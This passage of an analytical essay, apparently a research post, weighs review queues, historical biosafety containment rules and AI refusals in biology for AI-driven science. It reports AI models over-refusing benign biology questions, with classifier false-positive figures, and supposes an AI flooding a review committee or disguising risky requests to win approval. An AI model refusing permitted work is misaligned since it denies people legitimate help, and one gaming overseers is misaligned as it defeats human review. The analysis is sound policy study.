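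Richard Engler, a chemist at the law firm Bergeson & Campbell who testified to the Senate for an industry coalition, blames vague wording in the law. The firm's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports his argument that terms such as "may present unreasonable risk" have led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, even some biodegradable ones that meet its own standards for safer ingredients. His clients want fewer restrictions, but the figures support the complaint about inconsistency, which a proof checker would have avoided by giving the same answer in 2019 and 2023.

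### Why AI can't simply do the reviewing

AI could help the committee, but much less than it helps a verifier that works with formal proofs. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues can let an untrusted AI search for them.

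A claim that a molecule is harmless can't be checked quickly, because it covers every dose, every person and every other drug that person might be taking. One well-documented poisoning, by contrast, can show that a molecule is dangerous. Even if an AI wrote an excellent 400-page safety case, reviewers would still have to find out whether the experiments happened, whether the cells in the dish respond as a liver does, and what the AI left out.

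Some of the missing evidence also has to come from real-world testing. To be 95% confident that a drug seriously injures fewer than one person in 10,000, you would need to give it to about 30,000 people and see no such injuries. A better AI can't reduce that number by reasoning alone, unless it has a model of the body that people have good grounds to trust.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, an AI system's developers should bear the burden of showing that it is safe. It seems sensible to ask the same of laboratories that want exceptions, but someone independent still has to check what they submit. AI can speed up this checking by looking up similar chemicals, spotting missing tests and redoing the statistics, but it can also slow it down by helping applicants write longer applications.

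### The queue

Even a committee that judges well may be too slow. Suppose that it can complete μ reviews a month and receives λ requests. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each review takes varies randomly, and one team deals with them in order. The mean time from application to decision, in months, is then

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The formula applies only while λ is less than μ. The results below assume capacity for 100 reviews in a 30-day month.

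| Requests a month | Mean time to a decision | Mean number pending |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 160 | Keeps growing | Grows by 60 a month |

The wait rises steeply near full capacity because the committee can't save unused time from quiet days for when requests arrive in a burst. Going from 80 requests to 99 makes the average applicant wait 20 times as long. At 160, the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average. After a year, about 720 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take more than seven months to reach the front.

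Applications that come back for another review add to the committee's workload. Between October 2024 and March 2025, EPA completed 258 risk assessments, and 80 of them supplemented an earlier assessment of the same chemical, often because the company had sent new information. If 31% of the committee's reviews were repeats like these, 80 new requests a month would require about 116 reviews, and a committee that seemed to have plenty of spare capacity would fall further behind every month.

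### How long real reviews take

The law gives EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, with extensions of up to another 90. GAO found that EPA typically met the initial 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. According to Bergeson & Campbell, EPA completed 1,163 reviews in those years, and GAO found that EPA took 181 days or more between 53% and 90% of the time.

The delays have continued. On 28 May 2026, the American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under review, 416 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 cases in the backlog on 1 June, including exemption applications, down from 584 in January. At that pace, EPA would need about 18 years to clear the backlog.

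Under Little's law, the mean time to a decision in a steady queue equals the number of cases pending divided by the number completed per year. Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before. Dividing the 453 pending cases by 135 gives about 3.4 years. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different sources and the queue isn't steady, but it fits the firm's description of an average review time of "multiple years".

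The 18 chemicals that EPA both received and decided on in fiscal 2025 waited less than six months on average, which Bergeson & Campbell sees as a promising sign. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any chemical that took more than a year couldn't have been among the 18.

Companies cause some of the delay. On 1 April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were with companies that had to supply information or sign an order. But EPA is also losing reviewers. Michal Freedhoff, who ran its chemical safety office under President Biden, told the Senate in March 2026 that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year.

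Slow reviews also discourage people from applying. Companies sent 416 standard notices for new chemicals to EPA in fiscal 2017 and 167 in 2024. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but 16 of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed had experienced delays, and six said the review process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. When a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, the delay does harm. The queue doesn't include chemicals that companies gave up on before applying, so its length understates the burden of the process.

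### Drug trials and dangerous DNA

The FDA works much faster. A company applies to test a new drug in people, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 new applications to the agency's drug centre in 2025, not counting requests to treat patients outside trials or to test near-copies of existing biological drugs. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that the centre also received about 12,300 trial protocols that year, over 600 more than in 2024.

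Lumanity, a consultancy, says in *Five Reasons Why Development Programs Fail Pre-IND* that the FDA puts about one application in ten on hold. The FDA can also halt trials that have already begun. It imposed an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The newspaper linked the increase to newer cell and gene therapies, which have a shorter track record.

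Some of this speed comes from moving work to the applicants. Mikhail, an acting director at the FDA, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that companies fear holds and so "routinely over-submit data". The agency plans a pilot in which outside institutions, such as academic medical centres, check each part of an application before the FDA receives it. The FDA would comment on the parts as they arrive, but the 30-day clock would start only when the last one came in. This may well get drugs into trials sooner, but it would also make the 30 days a poor measure of how much work approval takes.

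Australia's system is also quick, with regulatory approval in as little as 21 to 28 days according to *Operation TrialBlazer*, a 2026 plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Its notification scheme relies on an ethics committee to review the trial, after which the sponsor notifies the national regulator.

SecureDNA, a system that DNA suppliers can use to screen orders, compares each order with a database of hazardous sequences and normally blocks a match. It handles exceptions by approving customers. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher with a good reason to order a listed sequence can get an exemption. A biosafety officer grants the researcher a signed digital token that identifies its holder and has start and end dates. The researcher presents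 the token with an order, and the supplier's system checks whether the token covers the hazards in that order.

The database already treats the sequence as a hazard, so the officer only has to decide whether this person, in this laboratory, can be trusted with it. That is much easier than working out whether the sequence is harmful, and it resembles the way some AI companies vet scientists before giving them access to less restricted models. A committee in Omohundro's scheme could similarly let a well-equipped laboratory print a whole class of new sequences, provided that nothing leaves the building. It would then assess locks, filters and staff instead of millions of genes. This wouldn't help with release, because good facilities don't protect anyone from what has left them.

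| | EPA: new chemicals | FDA: drug trials | SecureDNA: listed DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Risk from making, using and disposing of the chemical | Whether the proposed trial is safe enough | Whether the customer should have the sequence |
| Speed | 90-day target, often takes years | 30 days | Near-instant screening, then an officer's review for exemptions |
| If nobody answers | No | Yes | No |
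| Refusals | 1% blocked, 44% restricted | About 10% put on hold | Any match without an exemption |
| Error to worry about most | Holding back harmless chemicals | Missing a danger within 30 days | Leaving a hazard off the list |

The bottom row is a judgement about how each system is likely to fail, rather than a measured error rate.

### What silence means

EPA used to work more like the FDA. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* reports that under the 1976 law, a company could start selling a new chemical after 90 days if EPA didn't object. EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the rest from review, which let them go to market. Since 2016 it has had to make a finding on every one, and it estimates that this increased its workload about fivefold. The old system was faster largely because EPA left much of the verification undone, and workers and customers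 bore the risk.

An overloaded committee makes different mistakes depending on whether requests can proceed without an answer. Suppose it can review 100 of the 160 requests it receives each month, one request in 200 is dangerous, and a review catches 90% of the dangerous ones. If requests must wait for an answer, the committee approves a dangerous one about once every 20 months, and the backlog grows by 60 requests a month, nearly all harmless. If unanswered requests can proceed, those 60 go ahead without a review, and a dangerous request gets through about once every three months.

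Only the first policy is compatible with a conservative specification. The second would also let an AI get around the rule by submitting thousands of harmless requests, so that the committee falls behind and a harmful request is approved by default. Under the first policy, the same tactic would stop other people's work, which is bad but not dangerous in the same way.

The FDA can let silence count as approval because its reviewers deal with applications within the 30 days and a separate ethics board also has to approve the trial. Early trials are also small, and their volunteers know they are taking a risk. These safeguards would not protect the public from a new microbe released into a river. It seems reasonable to let silence count as approval for small experiments that people can stop, and to require explicit approval for anything that spreads or lasts.

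Congress has been arguing about the same choice. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Alex Padilla objected that a draft bill could let chemicals through when an understaffed EPA missed its deadline. Freedhoff compared this to going back to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, whose chemist had testified in favour of reform, replied that it could find only one special pathway in the draft that would let a chemical reach the market before EPA completed its review. Congress later postponed the changes.

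### If AI multiplies the requests

The EPA fell behind when it was receiving only about 500 notices and exemption applications a year. An AI that designs molecules could design that many in an afternoon. If AI tools doubled the committee's capacity to 200 reviews a month and it received 160 requests a month, each would take less than a day on average. But if the same tools helped laboratories submit four times as many requests, the committee would receive 640 a month and fall behind by 440 a month.

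Batching would let the committee review similar requests together. If a family of 20 enzymes took as long to review as four separate ones, the committee could review 500 requests a month instead of 100. But the approval has to hold for the most dangerous member of the family. This might be manageable for small changes to a well-studied enzyme, but it is risky for drug-like molecules, where one extra atom can turn a harmless one into a poison. At the Senate hearing, both parties supported standard approaches to assessing similar groups of chemicals.

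Risk tiers would give familiar requests a faster review. The draft bill proposed this, and a supporter says in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee transcript (2026) that "a one-size-fits-all review model does not reflect reality". Suppose that 120 of the 160 monthly requests are low-risk and take a fifth of the usual time. The total work then equals 64 ordinary reviews, well within the reviewers' capacity. But somebody has to decide which requests are low-risk, which is a smaller version of the original problem. An AI would also have a reason to make its requests look familiar. Tiers are safer when they depend on something simple to measure, such as the 10,000-kilogram limit for EPA's low-volume exemption.

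Fees could pay for more reviewers as requests increase, and they would discourage frivolous applications. But they wouldn't quickly increase the number of experienced toxicologists, and they would favour rich companies over university laboratories. Reviewers also need reliable funding. Industry fees fund about 25% of EPA's programme for new chemicals, according to the American Chemistry Council. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress extended the power to collect them only until 11 December 2026, which is a weak basis for hiring.

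If capacity doesn't keep up, officials will be tempted to spend less time on each review. EPA already faces this pressure with its long-delayed reviews of existing chemicals. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, June 2026) reports on an internal video that showed the agency's new approach to finishing them. A shorter review may be adequate, but if reviewers skip something important, they move the burden again, to the people exposed.

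A quota is probably the least burdensome way to limit the committee's workload. Each laboratory could submit a fixed number of requests, and its AI would have to choose the best ones. Suppose an AI designs 1,000 molecules, ten of which would work, and the quota is 50. A random selection would include an average of 0.5 working molecules. If the AI's selections were ten times as likely to work, they would include an average of five. A quota would therefore exclude fewer working molecules as AI became better at ranking its own ideas. Laboratories might split themselves into several applicants to get around the quota, and regulators would have to watch for that.

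The number of requests also depends on which step needs approval. If Insilico needed approval for every molecule it made, it would send the committee 60 to 200 requests per project. If it could make and test molecules freely on a contained site and needed approval only for release, it would send one request per project, for the candidate it wanted to try in people. By then it would also have cell and animal test results to show the committee.

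## What happened to research under earlier containment rules?

Earlier containment rules slowed the research they covered but permanently stopped very little of it. Biologists made human insulin in bacteria two years after the US government issued strict rules for gene splicing. Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after new security laws than before, though each paper cost much more.

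Rules can reduce what scientists produce by forbidding experiments, by adding paperwork, guards and waiting to the experiments they allow, or by being so unclear that scientists avoid permitted work. In the history of biology, forbidden experiments were probably the smallest of these three losses, but only because the rules forbade so little. Critics of conservative specifications mostly worry about this kind of loss.

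### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, and Berg decided not to insert the DNA.

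In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but biologists seem to have complied. Other recombinant DNA research continued.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

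The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room where people followed good habits, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. Researchers also had to put riskier genes into weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent about a year developing a strain of *E. coli* that died without nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory, and biologists who needed such a strain had to wait for it.

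The guidelines banned a few experiments altogether: cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for potent toxins, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. They later restricted cultures of more than ten litres as well.

These rules are the closest precedent for conservative physical specifications, since they combined containment with a ban on releasing new organisms. But they still allowed a biologist with the required lab and bacteria to clone almost any gene, including one nobody had studied before. A default-deny list of approved substances would have blocked nearly all of that work.

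### How insulin got through

Several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria to replace insulin from pigs and cows. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard University started from human tissue. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this, so the group flew to a British military site at Porton Down in September 1978. After weeks of work in the sealed suite, the group found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples and that it had cloned a rat gene. At Harvard, it could probably have tried again within days.

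Chemists at the City of Hope hospital in California, working with the new company Genentech, built the gene from laboratory chemicals instead. The strictest requirements didn't apply to synthetic DNA, so they could work in an ordinary laboratory. They announced success that same month, and the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982.

The rules therefore affected who made insulin first and how, but probably had little effect on when patients got it. It helped that there were two ways to make the same protein, whereas a rule against a particular drug molecule blocks every way of making it.

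Insulin would also have been easy to allow under a no-novel-release rule. The bacteria stayed in the tank, and the protein that left the factory was one that healthy people already make. Eli Lilly, the manufacturer, needed and received NIH's permission to grow more than ten litres of the bacteria.

Most contained work had resumed within two years of the 1974 letter, but biologists who wanted to release an organism waited much longer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had removed a gene from a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost to form on crops. NIH approved a field test in 1983, but opponents blocked it in court. The first authorised release of bacteria of this kind took place on a Californian strawberry patch in April 1987, almost 11 years after the guidelines banned such releases.

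### What persuaded NIH to loosen the rules

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant experiments from them. Some of the evidence for these changes concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists had grown since the 1920s and which survived poorly in the human gut. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that adding a gene or two to K-12 would not make it cause an epidemic.

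Basic biology helped as well. In 1977, researchers found that animal genes contain long stretches that the cell has to cut out before it can make a protein from the gene. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

NIH also tested the original fear. Its scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice.

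That experiment is a good argument for starting with strict containment. Scientists showed that the guidelines were too strict by running a test the guidelines allowed, much as the SafeOpt algorithm uses each safe measurement to enlarge the set of permitted settings. The guidelines were loosened partly because of the evidence, but also because companies wanted to use the technology and the political climate became more favorable to them after 1979.

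It is hard to say how much the pause and the rules held back science, because there was no similar field without a pause for comparison. It is also impossible to tell whether the rules prevented an accident, since we would also expect no accident if the experiments were harmless.

Successors to the guidelines still apply 50 years later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards in the laboratory while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to a comparison published with the draft (NIH, 2026), universities would give a written assurance that lasts four years instead of sending in annual updates on their biosafety committees.

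### The price of an anthrax paper

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 to control "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that would make the most dangerous weapons. Laboratories had to guard them, document every use and transfer, and submit their staff to background checks. The laws forbade few experiments, so they are a fairly good test of how much paperwork and security hinder research.

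Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman, at Carnegie Mellon University, published that test in 2010. They divided the number of research papers on anthrax and on Ebola by US funding for each pathogen, before and after 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was not a select agent. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the results as papers per million dollars, which can be converted to the cost per paper.

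| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

After the laws, an anthrax paper cost 5.7 times as much as before, and an Ebola paper 2.3 times as much. But a *Klebsiella* paper also cost 1.5 times as much, an increase the laws can't explain. If all three costs would have risen by the same factor without the laws, then the laws multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by about 3.7 and of an Ebola paper by about 1.5.

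Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the attacks, and a field that suddenly gets several times its usual budget can't produce several times as many papers straight away. Some of the money went on new laboratories and vaccine development, which may produce few papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* research doesn't correct for this, because that field got no similar boost in funding. The team also couldn't match grants to the papers they paid for. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the laws' effects, cautions against blaming the whole increase on the laws.

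The number of papers per year still rose, and new authors kept entering the field. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA Patriot Act* adds that US scientists did not leave in large numbers and that collaboration between US institutions did not suffer. But Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the laws had inhibited collaboration between US and foreign authors.

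Grant's interviews make it more plausible that the laws caused at least part of the extra cost. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that money for experiments was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for a top-security laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months just to start training in a laboratory one level below. Hensley's laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a sample, held in Germany, of the virus that had killed a US soldier.

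Researchers even had to record the exact volume of a sample when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. An inventory like this makes sense for plutonium, because weighing would reveal a missing gram, but much less for bacteria, because a thief could take a droplet too small to notice and grow as much as they liked. A containment rule that relies on measuring what goes in and out would impose the same chore on biologists for little benefit, although a laboratory robot could do the recording automatically.

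### Twenty-one paused projects

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011, two groups announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

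The pause covered 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. In some of the MERS work, scientists were trying to adapt the virus to mice so they could test treatments. By NIH's own judgement, nearly half of the stopped projects should not have been stopped. That is a high rate of false refusals, but 21 projects is a tiny share of the roughly 50,000 grants NIH supports.

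The pause ended in December 2017, when a federal committee began to review proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. It reviewed only three in its first five years. This could mean that very few scientists proposed such work, that NIH sent too little of it to the committee, or that scientists had learned to avoid it. The rule applied to work that someone could "reasonably anticipate" would produce such a pathogen, but government auditors complained in 2023 that nobody had defined the phrase.

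### A ban that depends on the result

The rules have changed twice since then, at least on paper. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described a policy that would have sent more experiments to special review. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers welcomed the order, but several experts found its wording vague enough to cover low-risk studies with large benefits.

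The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. An independent board must first review any project that might produce such an outcome.

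The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the board and 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance. Universities have until January 2027 to create their own review committees. The suspensions from 2025 stay in force until the board and the guidance exist.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a *Science* article that SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* excerpts and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries in Chinese. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and didn't use the pathogen itself.

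One explanation for the tuberculosis suspensions may be the way scientists study antibiotics. To find out how a new drug works, they often grow bacteria in it and look for the mutations that let a few survive. This deliberately produces resistant bacteria, which is one of the seven outcomes. A strict reading of the rules could therefore stop a standard step in developing an antibiotic.

The same difficulty arises with the AI-designed bacteriophages from the Arc Institute and Stanford, some of which could kill bacteria that resisted the natural virus. The policy counts microbes that kill any "other living organism" as biological agents, which literally includes viruses that kill bacteria. Under that reading, the project altered a biological agent's host range. It would fall outside the ban only because a virus that kills *E. coli* is unlikely to harm society, and somebody would have to make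 that judgement.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

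Penalties make the uncertainty more expensive. A university that breaks the policy's reporting rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Suppose a university has 300 federally funded biology projects, and a new one has a 1% chance of triggering the full penalty for all of them. The expected loss is three projects' funding, and the expected gain is one project's. A cautious university would turn the project down even though it has a 99% chance of avoiding the penalty. Officials might never impose the full penalty, but the university has to decide without knowing whether they will.

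The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. There is no similar check on scientists who are overly cautious, so their safest choice is to send anything doubtful for review. The policy asks the board to answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but EPA's poor record of meeting its own 90-day target for new chemicals suggests that reviews could take longer.

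Some of these experiments could start a pandemic if they went wrong, and preventing that may justify stopping a few dozen projects. The policy's vagueness is also partly deliberate. It describes itself as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach, because a list of pathogens misses whatever nobody thought to include. A conservative specification would use a clear rule instead, such as "nothing new leaves this room". That rule forbids far more, but a scientist or an AI can tell in advance whether it applies, so it should cause much less of this kind of loss.

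The policy also lets scientists use computers to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government has blacklisted. The restrictions apply once scientists propose to make such an agent.

### When the FDA loosened the rules for devices

The FDA puts each type of medical device into one of three classes. Makers of Class III devices usually have to supply clinical evidence, and makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. In one survey of mostly young firms, this cost an average of $75 million for Class III devices and $24 million for Class II devices. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register.

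*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device to a lower regulatory class. It compares each type, before and after the move, with similar types that stayed in their class. If both followed the same trend before the move, a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the new rules.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
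| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patents | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by about 62%, but could be chance |
| New firms | 0.1 a year before, up 600% | Up 72%, judging by patents |
| Price of related procedures | Little change | Fell by 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the devices | Possible rise, but too few data to be sure | Fell by 61% to 71% |

Patents on former Class III devices rose by a large amount. The number of new firms rose by an even larger percentage, 600%, but this was an increase from only 0.1 to 0.7 firms a year for each type of device. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, written about an earlier version, described the evidence on injuries for this group as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". The results cover just 12 types of device, too few to rule out a real increase in harm.

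The firms with the least experience of the FDA responded most, submitting about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced firms. Nobody had forbidden these firms to make contact lenses, so much of what held them back was probably the cost of the process and not knowing how to get through it.

Rogers thinks lawsuits explain why devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. A company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that it had followed the FDA's rules, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved safety most. In 2015, the FDA deregulated a group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and the safety of those devices didn't change.

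This is decent evidence that penalties afterwards can sometimes replace checks beforehand. Penalties work when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for and a court can work out who caused it. A company whose microbe started a pandemic could not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a poor substitute for containment.

Rogers also found that loosening was safer for older types of device. On his estimates, the share of reports that were serious stopped rising once a Class III type had been around for about 30 years, or a Class II type for about 63. These thresholds are rough, but the pattern is plausible because engineers need time to learn how a device fails. The FDA also chose to move devices it already thought were fairly safe. The study therefore supports loosening the rules for familiar products, but it is much weaker evidence about the new molecules and materials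 that people want from AI.

### How AI differs from the biologists at Asilomar

These rules all covered a small part of science. Most biologists did not work on dangerous pathogens, and one who found the rules on anthrax too burdensome could study *Klebsiella* instead. A no-novel-release rule would apply to every new drug, microbe and material at once, so scientists could not avoid it by switching subjects. Past rules therefore can't show that science would survive a rule that broad.

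Earlier rules also relied heavily on honesty. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. By its own account, the team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The system could tolerate a lapse like this because the people involved did not want to hurt anyone and cared what their colleagues thought of them. An AI that searches for gaps in a rule might lack these motives, and so might a person who uses it to make a weapon.

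NIH could loosen its rules quickly because nearly all the experiments used the same host, E. coli K-12. Once scientists had shown that K-12 was feeble, the finding applied to experiments with thousands of different genes. New chemicals have no comparable shared feature, so the range of experiments permitted to an AI chemist would grow much more slowly than it did for the biologists. The same approach could work for an AI that confines itself to a few well-studied hosts or sealed reactors.

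Speed is another difference. If people have done 10,000 experiments of some kind without harm, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 cause harm. A laboratory that does 500 a year would then expect at most one harmful experiment about every seven years, which leaves plenty of time to notice the harm and change the rules. With the same rate of harm per experiment, an AI that does 500 a day could cause one harmful experiment a week.

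An AI's speed would also let it build a safety record sooner. It could finish 10,000 experiments in 20 days, and if none had caused visible harm, there would be pressure to loosen its rules immediately. But nobody would yet know about any harm that takes a year to appear.

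## Do scientists leave AI systems that refuse too much?

Some biologists take a question to another AI model when their usual one refuses it, but it is much less clear how many stop using the stricter model altogether. The closest real-world test is the biology safeguards that developers put on current models to keep people from getting help with biological weapons. These safeguards restrict information, while conservative physical specifications restrict actions, so they are evidence of how users react to refusals but not of whether physical rules would work.

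### One question, nine attempts

On 24 September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, published a small comparison of AI models. Their question was about a way of preparing patient samples. Most of the DNA in such a sample is usually the patient's own, which makes it hard to find the microbe causing an infection. Saponin, a soap-like chemical from plants, breaks open human cells but leaves most microbes intact, and an enzyme then destroys the human DNA that spills out. Quick asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

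bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model could search for papers and read them, and Quick graded the reports. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Effort | Grade | Cost | Time |
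|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Max | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Max | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | Max | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
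| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

Constantinides and Quick conclude that the open models gave "Opus-level answers in less time for a few pennies each". That is true of DeepSeek at maximum effort but overstates how well the others did. Only three of the seven open-weight runs were faster than Opus 5, and Kimi's best answer took 27 minutes and cost about a dollar. At high effort, the only setting used for Opus 5, no open model got a better grade. The facts in every report were very accurate. The models mostly lost marks for trusting their sources too much, for example by repeating a study's claim that the method misses RNA viruses, though the study never tested for them. A biologist whom Opus 5.5 had refused could have had one of the two best answers three and a half minutes later, for five cents.

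The comparison used one prompt and one judge, who had also written the question and doesn't appear to have graded the answers blind. DeepSeek's grade rose from 60% to 85% with a change of setting, so a different question could easily change the ranking. The comparison also doesn't establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses questions like this one, because one refusal in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

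### How often do models refuse harmless questions?

Constantinides complains that Claude's refusals are inconsistent as well as strict. An Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer" (a very basic term for a short run of DNA letters), but in the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes similar inconsistency between models. After Nigeria's government asked researchers for a Lassa fever vaccine, a scientist who wanted to design one put the same question to three AI models and got different answers.

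Stories like these show that false refusals happen, but people who get one are much more likely to write about it than people who get a normal answer. Anthropic's figures are more informative. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for risky requests, flagged a question, it went to the less capable Opus 5 instead. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that the over-blocking "became a running joke" and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

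In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. If Anthropic is right to answer the questions that are no longer flagged, at least 85% of the old classifier's flags were false positives.

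That figure is a share of refusals. To calculate the share of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 refused, you would also need to know how many it answered. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 150 refusals are false, either. Anthropic expects some to be, because it sets the boundary to include a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless.

The update mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and it did the least for the scientists with the best reason to leave. Fable 5 still routed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

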